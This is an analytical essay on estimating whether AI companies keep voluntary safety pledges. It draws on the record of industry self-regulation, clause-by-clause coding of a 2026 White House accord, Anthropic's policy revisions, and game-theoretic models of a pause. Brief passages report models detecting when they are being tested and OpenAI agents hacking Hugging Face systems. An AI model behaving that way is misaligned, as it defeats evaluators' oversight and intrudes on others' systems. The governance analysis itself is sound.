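Corporate targets for cutting carbon emissions are easier to score because they come with numbers and deadlines. In *Nature Climate Change*, Lu (2025) tracked 1,041 firms whose targets ended in 2020. Of these, 88 (9 per cent) missed their targets and 320 (31 per cent) never reported an outcome. The other 633 (61 per cent) met their targets. If all the unreported targets had been met, the success rate would be about 92 per cent. The true rate is probably much closer to 61, since a firm that hits its target has good reason to announce it.

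These firms faced few consequences for missing their targets. The media covered only three of the 88 misses, and the study found no significant stock market reaction and no significant change in the tone of press coverage or in the firms' environmental ratings. A summary of the research, *Accountability of Corporate Emissions Reduction Targets*, also reports no significant effect on shareholder proposals and suggests that low public awareness may explain the lack of consequences. In the previous section's model, both p (the chance that outsiders catch a breach) and R (the loss if they do) were close to zero.

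Yet most firms met their targets. They had chosen the targets themselves, presumably knowing roughly what they could manage, and the pandemic reduced industrial activity in the final year. The 61 per cent success rate is therefore a generous starting estimate of the chance that an AI company would keep a promise that cost it months of sales.

### Nuclear operators: peers, insurers and a regulator

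American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) after the 1979 Three Mile Island reactor accident. Reason's *Insuring Nuclear Safety* reports that the plan from the beginning was to link a plant's insurance to INPO's inspections. World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture* reported that teams including experts from other power companies have reviewed every American reactor about every two years, and that the operator's chief executive hears the criticism in person.

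According to slides on INPO published by CSIS, a Washington think tank, a bad review affects the plant's insurance premium and coverage, INPO can take its complaint to the company's board, and its pressure can lead to a shutdown. Some members challenged INPO during its first five years, and senior executives responded with a review that gave it more authority. James Ellis, a former head of the institute, also credits its independence from its members and its exclusive focus on nuclear safety.

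INPO could also call on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal agency that licenses reactors. King and Lenox quote the political scientist Joseph Rees, who called the commission a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". They note that INPO twice passed its assessment of a plant to the commission, which in one case ordered a shutdown.

The evidence for INPO's success is weaker than the evidence for Responsible Care's failure. Rees, in *Hostages of Each Other*, judged that self-regulation had transformed nuclear safety, and in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*, a consultant told E&E News that INPO's oversight goes well beyond the regulator's. But Gamper-Rabindran and Finger point out that when nearly every company in an industry joins a programme at once, there are hardly any non-members to compare them with. INPO also keeps its reports confidential. A hostile report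 from the Project on Government Oversight, *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996), argued that the industry could not be trusted to regulate itself and that the regulator lacked the resources or the commitment to do the job. If so, the threat of the regulator stepping in was weaker than Rees believed.

Admirers of INPO have treated it as a supplement to government regulation, not a replacement. When a White House commission considered a similar body for oil companies after the Deepwater Horizon spill, the commission's co-chairman said any such body would be in addition to strong federal regulation (Claims Journal, 2010).

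### Chemical weapons: companies that asked for inspectors

The trade association that ran Responsible Care also supported the Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans chemical weapons and provides for international inspections of civilian chemical plants. Its representatives advised the negotiators on inspection rules, and companies opened their plants to trial inspections before the treaty was complete. The association then lobbied the United States Senate to ratify the treaty, which the Senate did in 1997.

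The companies had their own reasons. They wanted to distance their industry from poison gas. They also stood to lose exports if the United States did not join the treaty, which restricts trade in certain chemicals with non-members. The treaty's rules would bind their foreign competitors too. By hosting trial inspections, the companies could find out whether inspectors could do their work without learning trade secrets, and help shape the procedures if they could not.

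This support was much more informative than a general endorsement of arms control would have been. The companies backed a specific text and gave up staff time and some privacy to test it, when they could have opposed it over confidentiality. Their support also led to a legal duty.

Many of the same firms thus took part in a weak voluntary code and supported a strong inspection treaty at about the same time. Their interests and the design of each arrangement probably explain the difference, since the character of the companies can't.

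### What the stronger arrangements had in common

| Arrangement | Who checked | What followed a failure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care before 2002 | Each company checked itself | Gentle pressure from other members; no expulsions | No gain on pollution relative to non-members; fewer accidents |
| Business Roundtable statement | Nobody | Nothing | No company that faced a shareholder proposal accepted that it had to change |
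| Emissions targets for 2020 | Mostly the companies themselves | No visible penalty | 61% met, 9% missed, 31% disappeared |
| INPO | Peers and INPO's own staff | Higher insurance costs, pressure on the board, referral to the regulator | Credited with large safety gains, but with no comparison group |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | International inspectors | Legal penalties | Inspection became compulsory |

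Monitoring matters most, because nobody can penalize a breach that goes unnoticed. *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) names the main threats to self-regulation as adverse selection (bad performers join for the good name), moral hazard (members stop trying once they have it) and free riding (everyone hopes that the others will do the work). King and Lenox compare a weak code to a "smoke screen" that makes good and bad companies look alike. They propose that "informed outsiders" impose the sanctions, because outsiders have less reason to be lenient and antitrust law limits a trade association's power to punish its members.

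Expulsion is a limited safeguard because it only hurts a company if membership is valuable, and an association that expels its worst member loses that company's fees and any influence over it. INPO had a better sanction, since a poor rating cost a utility money while it remained a member.

A regulator that can step in helps with both problems. In the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King says that effective programmes discipline their members through the threat of government regulation or the power of campaign groups, and that the more successful ones often use third parties to check compliance. There are too few cases to tell how much each feature contributes. INPO had monitoring, penalties and a regulator together, while Responsible Care at first had no strong form of any of them.

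### From the studies to a starting probability

The emissions targets and Responsible Care suggest splitting the estimate into two parts. Let *a* be the probability that the company would do the promised thing even if it had never made the pledge. Let *k* be the probability that the pledge makes it comply when it otherwise would not. The probability that the company does what it promised is then

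a + (1 − a) × k.

A fairly high success rate is compatible with a *k* near zero. If 60 per cent of the firms with emissions targets would have met them anyway, a success rate of 61 per cent implies a *k* of only about 0.03. If half would have, the same success rate implies a *k* of 0.22. We can't tell from the study which is right.

No study measured *k* directly, so these values are judgements. For a pledge that nobody outside the company checks, a *k* between 0 and 0.1 fits the Roundtable and the pollution results from Responsible Care. A measurable target with a deadline but no penalty might justify 0.1 to 0.3. For an arrangement like INPO, with outside inspection, financial penalties and a regulator that can step in if needed, 0.6 to 0.8 seems reasonable, though this is the least certain of the three estimates because there is no comparison group.

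Suppose a company promises to hold back any model that fails an outside safety test. Delay is expensive, so the assessor sets *a* at 0.2. If nobody outside the company checks whether it obeys the result, *k* is perhaps 0.1, and the starting probability is 0.28. With inspectors, fines and a regulator, *k* might be 0.7, and the probability rises to 0.76. Now suppose the company promises only to hire an auditor, which it would probably have done anyway to please its customers. If *a* is 0.7, the probability is 0.73 even with *k* at 0.1. This weakly enforced promise is almost as likely to be kept as the strongly enforced promise to hold back a model, but the pledge adds only 0.03 to the probability. A legislator deciding whether the pledge can replace a law should look at *k*, while an investor who only wants to predict what the company will do can use the total.

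### Where AI differs

Only a handful of companies build frontier models, which could make their pledges more reliable than the chemical industry's. Companies in a small group can watch one another more easily, and a large one may care enough about the industry's reputation to do more than its share. King and Lenox cite the small number of operators as one reason for INPO's success. But they also note that government regulation reduced economic competition among those operators, whereas AI companies compete fiercely.

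AI companies also resemble the chemical industry in why they make pledges. Nash observes that American trade associations' environmental codes emerged in industries that the public considered untrustworthy or inherently unsafe. King and Lenox add that chemical companies were protecting their shared reputation, which they could do by improving public perceptions as well as by reducing pollution. The White House accord followed a summer of alarming incidents, so AI companies face the same temptation to improve perceptions without reducing risk.

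Evidence goes out of date sooner in AI because the technology develops quickly. Researchers could follow chemical plants for ten years or more because a plant's purpose and emissions changed slowly. An AI company may replace its leading model, and the policy that covers it, within a year, so a pledge can become obsolete before anyone has established whether the company kept it.

Few AI pledges have yet been tested under pressure, and outsiders have little data for judging those that have. King and Lenox could do their study because the law required thousands of plants to report emissions in a common format, and they warned that similar research would be almost impossible in many industries. AI has no comparable public record, and any single company will have only a short history of kept and broken pledges.

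The comparison with other industries is so loose that new evidence about the company should be able to change the starting probability quickly. The assessor can allow for this by treating the starting probability as if it came from only a few pledges, say four. If the assessor starts at 0.28 and then finds that the company kept three of four comparable pledges, the new estimate is (0.28 × 4 + 3) ÷ 8, or about 0.52. The company's earlier pledges have to be comparable both in subject and in how much they require the company to give up, since publishing four reports on time doesn't show that a company would delay a product.

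## Reading the wording: is the pledge specific enough to be broken?

The starting probabilities in the previous section apply only if people can tell, when a pledge falls due, whether the company kept it. Some wording makes this impossible because no conduct would count as a breach. Outsiders then can't catch the company breaking its pledge, so *p* in the earlier model is zero, and an insincere company gets praise without giving anything up. Such a pledge is cheap talk even if the person who made it was sincere.

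### Seven questions for each clause

An assessor first needs the statement's exact text, date, version and speaker. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary frontier safety framework, has a changelog with six versions from September 2023 to April 2026, so a quotation without a version number may come from a text that Anthropic has since replaced. The speaker matters because two people at the same company can promise different things, as when Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would take embedded evaluators and Greg Brockman, the company's president, signed the White House accord.

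The assessor then splits the text into clauses and asks seven questions of each:

1. Who acts? A named company can break a promise, but "the industry" can't.
2. What will it do? Outsiders can recognise publishing or hiring. They will struggle to recognise "prioritising".
3. On which systems? A promise about released models may leave out the ones a company uses only internally.
4. What triggers the act? It could be a date, an event such as a release, or a finding that the company itself makes.
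5. By when? Without a deadline, a company that has done nothing can always reply that it is still working on it.
6. What evidence will show it? Outsiders may get a published report, an auditor's letter or nothing at all.
7. Who judges whether the company has done it?

The answers have to come from the text, since guessing what the company meant would make almost any pledge look specific. Some questions can go unanswered without harm (a permanent duty needs no trigger, for example), but a clause that sets no deadline, specifies no evidence and names no judge is very hard to break. As a final check, the assessor tries to describe in one sentence conduct that would break the clause, and if that is impossible, the clause commits the company to nothing.

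### The White House accord, clause by clause

President Trump published the accord on Truth Social on 29 September 2026. According to The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence*, Amodei and Musk signed it with him for Anthropic and xAI, as did Google's Sundar Pichai, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, Nvidia's Jensen Huang and OpenAI's Brockman. The "Super Intelligence" in its title is Trump's preferred name for AI (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*), so the accord isn't limited to future superhuman systems.

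The whole text runs to 308 words by the count in AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage*. The signatories start from the belief that every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely. Each company, they continue, should have four layers of controls and audits:

- "robust internal controls" that monitor the capabilities and alignment of its models (alignment is roughly how far a model behaves as people intend) during training and deployment, in areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and that ensure the models do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways
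- an internal team with the power to ensure that the controls work as intended and that someone fixes any problems
- an independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses whether the controls work as intended
- an independent committee of the board that oversees the work, receives the reports and makes sure that someone fixes the problems

They also promise to meet regularly to set standards and best practices, and accept that it may one day make sense to turn these steps into law. Near the end they add that "each of our companies are committed to doing this".

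Readers disagree about whether the four layers amount to a pledge. Connor Martin, who used to negotiate national-security agreements with companies for the US Treasury, objects to the phrase that introduces them, "we believe each company should implement". In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, he writes that any government lawyer would strike out "believe" and "should" because they are unfalsifiable, and that "will" appears only in the promise to hold meetings. He is right about the introductory phrase, but the sentence near the end does state a commitment, so it seems fair to hold the signatories to all four layers.

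The table gives one coding of the September text.

| Question | Internal controls | Internal team | External auditor | Board committee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who acts? | Each company | Each company | Each company | Each company |
| What act? | Partly: "robust" has no definition | Partly: "empower" has no definition | Partly: "independent" has no definition | Partly: "independent" has no definition |
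| On which systems? | Partly: "frontier models", with no threshold | Partly: the same models | Partly: the same models | Partly: the same models |
| What triggers it? | Training and deployment | Permanent duty | Missing: no event or interval | Missing: no event or interval |
| By when? | Missing | Missing | Missing | Missing |
| What evidence? | Missing | Missing | Missing: no duty to publish | Missing: reports go to the committee only |
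| Who judges? | Partly: the company's own team and the auditor it picks | Partly: the board committee | Missing | Missing |

Critics noticed the undefined terms at once. In Nautilus' *"Morally Binding" AI Safety Pledge Mocked*, the AI governance specialist Luiza Jarovsky complains that the accord doesn't define "alignment" or "robust internal controls" or provide a way to measure either. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, objects that companies can still define the scope and scale of their own oversight. Even the Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, which is friendly to the accord, raises the question of what agency or document would settle whether a company's controls are robust.

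The word "independent" may cause more trouble in practice. In September Anthropic announced that the consulting firm Accenture would provide embedded evaluators. Accenture also has a business relationship with another part of Anthropic to promote the use of its AI tools, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). Readers of the accord could disagree about whether Accenture counts as independent, and the text would not settle the question. Anthropic's policy is much clearer about the people who review its risk reports. It bars reviewing organisations from having a financial interest in Anthropic, and the individuals involved from having close personal relationships with anyone who works there.

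The clause on hacking comes closest to promising a result, but its grammar allows two readings. If the signatories are promising that their models will not break into other people's systems, a company breaches the accord the first time one of its models does, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face in July. If the clause only describes what the controls are for, a company could have a dozen such incidents and still comply, as long as it had controls.

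A signatory can still break the accord, but only at a basic level. In December the signatories set a deadline of the end of 2026 for the internal team and the external auditor, which fills two of the blanks under "By when?". A signatory that has no external auditor on 1 January 2027 will have broken its word, however generously one reads "robust". Outsiders could in principle check whether the team, the auditor and the committee exist, but not whether they are any good. AI Central claims that every signatory already operates all four layers. If so, *a*, the probability that the companies would have done these things anyway, is close to 1 and the accord adds very little.

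### A checkable promise and an uncheckable one

Anthropic promises in version 3.1 of its policy, which took effect on 2 April 2026, to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. The report must cover all its publicly deployed models and any internal models that it decides pose significant extra risks. It must set out the threats Anthropic considered, the test results, the protections in place and why the company thinks the benefits justify the remaining risk. If one report comes out on 1 March, the next is due by 1 September, so anyone can check whether it is late. Anthropic also says it will commission an outside review of its compliance with the main procedures about once a year.

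By contrast, Anthropic says it "will strive to avoid" making the goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals, less ambitious "simply because we are unable to achieve them". If it lowers a goal, it can say that it did strive, or that inability wasn't the only reason, and no outsider could show otherwise. Anthropic promises to keep old Roadmaps online, so readers will at least be able to see that the goal was lowered. It also says that the goals are not hard commitments, so the promise is weak but not misleading.

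Other clauses are weaker than they look. Anthropic gives itself 30 days to publish a discussion of any internal model that needs one, but the 30 days begin when Anthropic determines that the model falls within the policy, so delaying the determination would delay the deadline. Anthropic also promises either to keep its practices in line with what a Risk Report describes or to report noteworthy changes. It could therefore drop a protection without breaking this promise as long as it reported doing so, although it adds that it should make a strong attempt to stop lasting changes from significantly increasing the risk.

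### Measuring specificity

One assessor's coding may reflect that assessor's opinion of the company. A common remedy is to have two people code the text separately and compare the results. Raw agreement flatters them, since two people who ticked boxes at random would often match, so researchers usually report a statistic such as Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement).

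Asking the seven questions of each of the accord's four layers gives 28 boxes. Suppose one coder marks 10 of them as answered, the other marks 12, and they agree on 24. Observed agreement is 24/28, or 0.86. Chance agreement is (10/28 × 12/28) + (18/28 × 16/28), or 0.52. Kappa is therefore about 0.70, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

A high kappa shows that the coders understand the questions in the same way, but it doesn't show that the pledge is specific, because they can agree perfectly that a text contains no deadline. A better test of specificity is to give the coders short descriptions of conduct and ask which ones breach the pledge. Under the accord, they would presumably all say that having no auditor is a breach. They might disagree about an auditor that also sells the company's products, or one that had four days to do the work. Each disagreement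 identifies a word that needs a definition. If the coders agree that nothing on the list is a breach, the pledge is probably empty.

Published commentary on the accord is already split in this way. Martin calls its language "conspicuously noncommittal", while the Cato Institute considers the industry's commitments "explicit and clear". Both were describing the same text, but Martin was looking at the verbs and Cato at the list of things to be done.

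Software can help check whether the commitments in long documents are specific. Julia Bingler, Mathias Kraus, Markus Leippold and Nicolas Webersinke built an index of cheap talk about climate change, described in *How Cheap Talk in Climate Disclosures Relates to Climate Initiatives, Corporate Emissions, and Reputation Risk* (2024). They used ClimateBERT, a language model with extra training on climate text, and trained it further on paragraphs labelled by people. It sorts the paragraphs of a company's annual report by whether they concern the climate, contain a commitment or action, and are specific. The index is the share of commitment paragraphs that are non-specific. A report with 40 commitment paragraphs, 26 of them non-specific, would score 0.65.

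Bingler and her colleagues applied the index to large companies in the MSCI World share index. Voluntary climate disclosure was associated with more cheap talk, and only targeted engagement by investors was associated with less. Companies with higher cheap talk scores also tended to have more negative news coverage and faster growth in emissions. These correlations suggest that vague wording is a warning sign, but they don't prove that it leads to worse conduct.

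Anyone can calculate a rough version of the index by hand for an AI pledge. A commitment counts as specific if it has both a recognisable act and a date, and the score is the share of commitments that are not specific. The accord contains five commitments, counting the promise to meet, and in September none of them had a date, so the score was 1. The December deadlines for the team and the auditor bring it down to 0.6. A stricter rule that also required public evidence would leave it at 1, so an assessor should publish the rule along with the score. Companies could also learn to lower their scores by adding dates to promises that require nothing of them.

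Researchers have begun to do something similar for AI companies' own policies. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) uses 65 weighted criteria to assess what twelve frameworks commit their companies to do in identifying, analysing, treating and governing risk. A full policy probably needs a longer list than the seven questions that are enough for a one-page accord.

### Is it too early to be precise?

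Companies have a legitimate reason to leave some details open, because a threshold set early may turn out to measure the wrong thing. Developers can also game it by adjusting a model until it passes the test without making it any safer. Anthropic writes that it "cannot presently give highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a risk threshold, or on which protections the model will then need. It has also found lists of required controls for future models "overly rigid", and now prefers to ask for a strong argument that the risk is under control.

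The state of testing supports Anthropic here. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, told NPR that evaluations are becoming less accurate as systems grow more complex. Dan Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, has warned that models increasingly detect when someone is watching them, which makes their behaviour in tests a poor guide to their behaviour elsewhere. Legislators also struggle with definitions. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), from the Institute for Security and Technology, gives the example of a 2022 American law on reporting cyber incidents, which still had no settled definition of a reportable "critical" incident four years later.

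This is a good argument for leaving technical thresholds open, but it doesn't explain why a pledge has no deadline or judge. A company can say when a report is due, who will read it and whether the public will see it without knowing what next year's models can do. When an outside review takes place, for example, Anthropic's policy requires the company to give the reviewers the Risk Report within a week of submitting it to the board, and to ask them for public comments within 30 days. The policy is weaker on when a review must happen. It requires one only if the report covers a "highly capable" model and is "significantly redacted", and Anthropic decides whether both conditions hold.

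Evaluators can also set working conditions in advance. Several have adopted a standard called AEF-1, under which an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biology capabilities, disclosed that OpenAI had agreed to give it five business days with the Astra model before release but gave it four. A signatory could also give its auditor only four days without breaking the accord.

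The accord's auditor clause could have answered all seven questions without a technical threshold. It could have read, "By 31 December 2026, each signatory will appoint an auditor that does no other business with it. The auditor will have 20 business days with every frontier model, as defined in an annex, before public release. It will publish its findings within 30 days, and a panel that the signatories do not control will rule on complaints." The companies might well have refused to sign this, but they couldn't have given immature science as the reason.

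A company can follow precise procedures in full and still achieve nothing. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) quotes Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, who warns that outside evaluations could become "a checkbox exercise" unless they come with measurement standards, a duty to fix faults and a clear division of responsibilities. Anthropic's yearly compliance review has this limit by design, since it covers procedure but not substantive outcomes.

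Promises about the risk itself will therefore have to use some broad words, but broad words can still be binding. Courts regularly decide whether a driver took "reasonable care", although no statute lists every careless act. This works because the court, rather than the driver, decides what counts as reasonable. "Robust internal controls" could work the same way if someone outside the company had the final say on what counts as robust. An assessor should look at the seventh answer before dismissing a vague clause.

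### Common mistakes

The easiest mistake is to assess the press coverage instead of the document. The Tribune reported that the accord "mandates" four layers, but the accord uses "should". NPR described a pledge to monitor whether AI systems follow "human intentions and values", but the accord uses "alignment". An assessor relying on NPR's article would look for a promise about values that the companies hadn't made. The signatories' own summaries are no more reliable. According to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), Zuckerberg posted that the leaders of every major American lab "have committed to implementing" the controls. That is much firmer than the accord's wording, "we believe each company should".

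A long or technically detailed pledge can still be imprecise. Anthropic's policy is many times longer than the accord and contains far more checkable promises, but some of its most detailed passages are among the hardest to check. One of its thresholds, for AI that can automate AI research, counts as crossed if AI progress is twice as fast as Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and that help is a plausible cause. In Anthropic's example, a normal year's progress is equivalent to a 9-fold increase in computing power, so double the rate means an 81-fold increase. But nobody can observe how fast progress would have been without AI's help, so two honest analysts could study the same year and disagree about whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold.

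## Pledges that depend on rivals or governments acting first

A conditional pledge binds a company only if rivals or governments act first, so even a precise one requires nothing if they never do. With an escape clause, the company's standard applies from the first day, but the company may lower it in stated circumstances. Both reduce *q*, the probability in the earlier model that the company ever has to do the costly thing.

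Escape clauses and conditional pledges differ most when nobody is sure what rivals are doing, which is most of the time. A company with an escape clause has to keep its safeguards until it can show that the exception applies, while a company with a conditional pledge can carry on as before until somebody shows that the condition holds. Anthropic has moved from an escape clause to conditional pledges, and outsiders can trace the change because it keeps old versions of its policy online.

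### Anthropic's policy from 2023 to 2026

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, adopted on 19 September 2023, set out AI Safety Levels, which matched each level of dangerous capability with the protections a model at that level would need. Anthropic wrote that the scheme "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" whenever its progress outran its safety procedures (quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*).

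The original exception let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund's commentary for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). Anthropic gave the example of a case where a bad actor was developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and where AI could help with the defence.

Version 2.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 15 October 2024, no longer required an emergency or a bad actor for Anthropic to lower its safeguards. Anthropic might lower them if any other developer passed one of Anthropic's capability thresholds, or was about to, without "equivalent" protections. If Anthropic lowered them, it would invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate the risk.

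Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still began by calling the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards, but put the exception in a footnote. Williams and Freund observe that the exception made every commitment in the policy conditional in principle.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026 and no longer contained the promise to pause. Anthropic now divided its safety measures into three groups:

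- Plans that it expects to carry out whatever other companies do. For example, it will maintain or improve its existing ASL-3 protections, which are meant to stop people with basic technical training from using its models to make chemical or biological weapons.
- Recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it "cannot unilaterally and unconditionally commit" to following. They include security strong enough to stop well-resourced attackers from stealing the most capable models.
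- Three commitments that depend on what competitors do, which Anthropic lists in an appendix.

Anthropic cited a collective action problem as its reason. It argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead with weak protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. It added that this situation had not yet arisen.

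Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic changed the starting point for future protections without lowering any it already had. The old policy started with a high standard, which Anthropic could lower if competitors did not match it. The new policy starts with a lower standard, which Anthropic will raise if competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead.

Anthropic had revised the policy four more times by July 2026. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (Anthropic, 2026) added that the company "would strongly consider pausing" in cases outside the appendix. Anthropic (2026) explained on its page of policy updates that it had always been free to pause, so the added sentence reassures readers but creates no new duty. Version 3.2 let the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose Anthropic's board, request outside reviews of its Risk Reports and approve the reviewers.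 Version 3.3 revised the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons.

In version 3.4, effective 8 July, Anthropic changed the threshold, described earlier, for AI that automates AI research. Suppose human researchers alone would have achieved a 3-fold gain this year, measured as an equivalent increase in computing power, and AI tools raise it to 9-fold, the same as last year's gain. A 9-fold gain is two years' worth of 3-fold gains, so AI has doubled the rate of progress and the threshold in version 3.1 could apply. The threshold in version 3.4 would not, because the overall pace has not risen since last year. Anthropic argues that a steady trend may continue, whereas the threshold is meant to catch the start of runaway self-improvement. That is a fair argument, but two of the three commitments that depend on competitors apply only to models Anthropic considers "highly capable",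 a term it has tied to this threshold. Those commitments will therefore probably take effect later, if at all.

### What Anthropic promises if competitors act

The three commitments are in Appendix A, and their wording is the same in version 3.4 as in version 3.0.

| Condition | Evidence Anthropic requires | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic is in the lead: it has, or is about to have, a highly capable model | "clear evidence that no other competitor will soon develop such a model" | To require a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, and to delay as needed, but only for as long as it believes it has "a significant lead" |
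| Competitors have strong safety measures | "strong evidence" that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk | To "meet or exceed the overall risk reduction posture of these competitors", and to delay until it can |
| A competitor has a better protection | "strong evidence" that the protection is significantly better and that Anthropic could match it at comparable or lower cost | To make "a significant effort" to match it, though it "will not necessarily delay" |

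These commitments leave out the case that worries people most. Suppose Anthropic has a highly capable model and four competitors are close behind, three of them careful and one reckless. Anthropic is not far enough ahead to meet the first condition, and the reckless competitor prevents it from meeting the second. Anthropic therefore doesn't have to delay anything, though it may have to copy a useful protection from one of the careful companies.

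A single competitor can therefore release Anthropic from the second commitment. If each of the four competitors independently has an 80 per cent chance of being demonstrably safe, the probability that they all are is 0.8⁴, or about 0.41. In the earlier model's main example, a pledge needed an even chance of binding the company before inspection could separate sincere companies from insincere ones, and 0.41 falls short of that. Anthropic also needs strong evidence about each competitor. It concedes that in many cases it "will not have enough information to determine that the relevant scenario applies", and will then use its best judgment.

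Anthropic does accept some burdens if it goes ahead in a dangerous race. It may decide to proceed partly because other companies' models already create much of the risk, an argument it calls marginal risk analysis. If it also judges that the industry's overall risk is high, its Risk Report must compare its models and protections with competitors' and describe what it has done to encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report. Anthropic could still release the model, but it would have to tell the public that it considered the industry's risk high.

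### Escape clauses at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta

Other developers also allow for careless rivals, in quite different ways. In its Preparedness Framework of April 2025, OpenAI reserved the right to reduce its safeguards if another developer released a dangerous system without comparable safeguards. Before doing so, OpenAI would have to confirm that the release had happened, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and announce the change publicly. Its safeguards would also have to remain more protective than the other developer's.

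In its February 2025 Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind described some protections as recommendations for the whole industry, since they do little good unless every relevant developer adopts them. It said that its own adoption might depend on whether others adopted them too. Anthropic took a similar position a year later.

In its Frontier AI Framework of February 2025, Meta said it would stop developing a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic attack if the company could not reduce the risk. A model doesn't uniquely enable an attack if a rival's model already on the market would do just as well. Because this comparison is part of how Meta defines danger, its duty to stop could disappear when a rival released a dangerous model, without Meta having to invoke an exception or tell anyone.

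OpenAI's clause was the easiest of the three to monitor because OpenAI promised to announce when it was using it. But staying ahead of a careless rival is a low standard. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, promised that the company will do as well as its competitors or better if all of them are transparently doing the right thing. Mowshowitz similarly objects in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that being as responsible as the least responsible major rival is no comfort, although he expects Anthropic to do much better than that by choice.

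All of these companies revise their frameworks, so an assessor should check the current version, including its footnotes and definitions, for such clauses.

### What the endorsements of a slowdown require

The statements that got the most attention in 2026 were about slowing down together. For each one, an assessor needs to know what must happen first, who must join, and who decides.

Amodei's position is narrower than some headlines suggested. His November essay calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He wants to slow it instead, through a law the essay outlines. Democratic governments would have to take part, and the United States would seek China's cooperation while keeping its controls on chip exports. Legislators would decide when the limits applied, so Anthropic would not be judging whether its own condition had been met.

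The same essay contains a promise that doesn't depend on rivals. Amodei believes AI can be built safely, and adds in brackets that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". This seems stronger than anything in Appendix A, but the condition is a belief held by Anthropic's leaders, who would have the most to lose by changing their minds. Outsiders could not tell whether the condition had been met unless the company told them.

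Sam Altman agreed with Amodei's September essay, but his promise for OpenAI concerned embedded evaluators, not pace. OpenAI made a more striking conditional pledge in its 2018 charter, which said the company would stop competing with and start helping any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI did. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years, which is unusually specific for a condition about a rival. But OpenAI left itself to judge whether the rival was value-aligned, and companies rarely judge their competitors that favorably.

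Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, said in January 2026 that he thought he would support a pause if every other company and country joined. He was answering an interviewer's hypothetical question, so this is an opinion rather than a pledge. His condition is also the most demanding, because any company or country could prevent the pause by refusing to join.

### Two games

Whether a conditional pledge can work depends on what a company would gain by breaking it. Suppose two developers each choose between pausing and racing. Each gets 4 if both pause and 2 if both race. If only one pauses, the one that pauses gets 0.

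In one version of the game, a company that races alone gets 3. Let *x* be the probability that the rival pauses. Pausing is worth 4*x* on average, and racing is worth 3*x* + 2(1 − *x*), or 2 + *x*, so pausing is better if *x* is more than two-thirds. A company that is certain its rival has paused will want to pause too, since it gets 4 instead of 3. Its only reason to race is the fear of pausing alone.

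Verification removes that fear. Each company can promise to stop on a given date if an inspector confirms that the other has stopped. Once both have stopped, neither gains by starting again, even in secret, so the pledge is self-enforcing. Talk alone would be less reliable because, as in the stag hunt, a company that intends to race also gains if its rival believes its promise to stop (a payoff of 3 instead of 2).

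In the other version, a company that races alone gets 5, perhaps because a few months' lead would win it most of the market. Racing is now worth 5*x* + 2(1 − *x*), or 2 + 3*x*, which is more than 4*x* for every value of *x*. Even a company that is certain its rival has paused will race, because 5 is better than 4. Verification without a penalty could make matters worse, because each company would learn when it is safe to cheat. To make pausing worthwhile, the expected penalty must be greater than 1. If an inspector catches four breaches in five, for example, the fine must exceed 1.25.

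The rival's response can serve as a penalty if it comes soon enough. Suppose the payoffs build up evenly over a 12-month pause, and one company starts racing on the first day. An inspector discovers this after *m* months, and the rival then races too. The company that cheated gets 5 × *m*/12 + 2 × (12 − *m*)/12, which is less than the 4 it would get by keeping to the pause if *m* is below 8. Detection in under eight months therefore makes cheating unprofitable without any fine. This works less well near an agreed end date, when little of the pause is left to lose, and it may not work at all if a short head start gives a company a permanent advantage.

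A pause also becomes harder to arrange as more companies have to join. In the version where a lone racer gets 3, a company might have four rivals, any one of which can ruin the pause by racing. Pausing is then its better choice only if the probability that all four will pause is above two-thirds. If their decisions are independent, each must be more than about 90 per cent likely to pause. Few people would have that much confidence in four competitors' promises, which is another reason to prefer inspection to reassurance.

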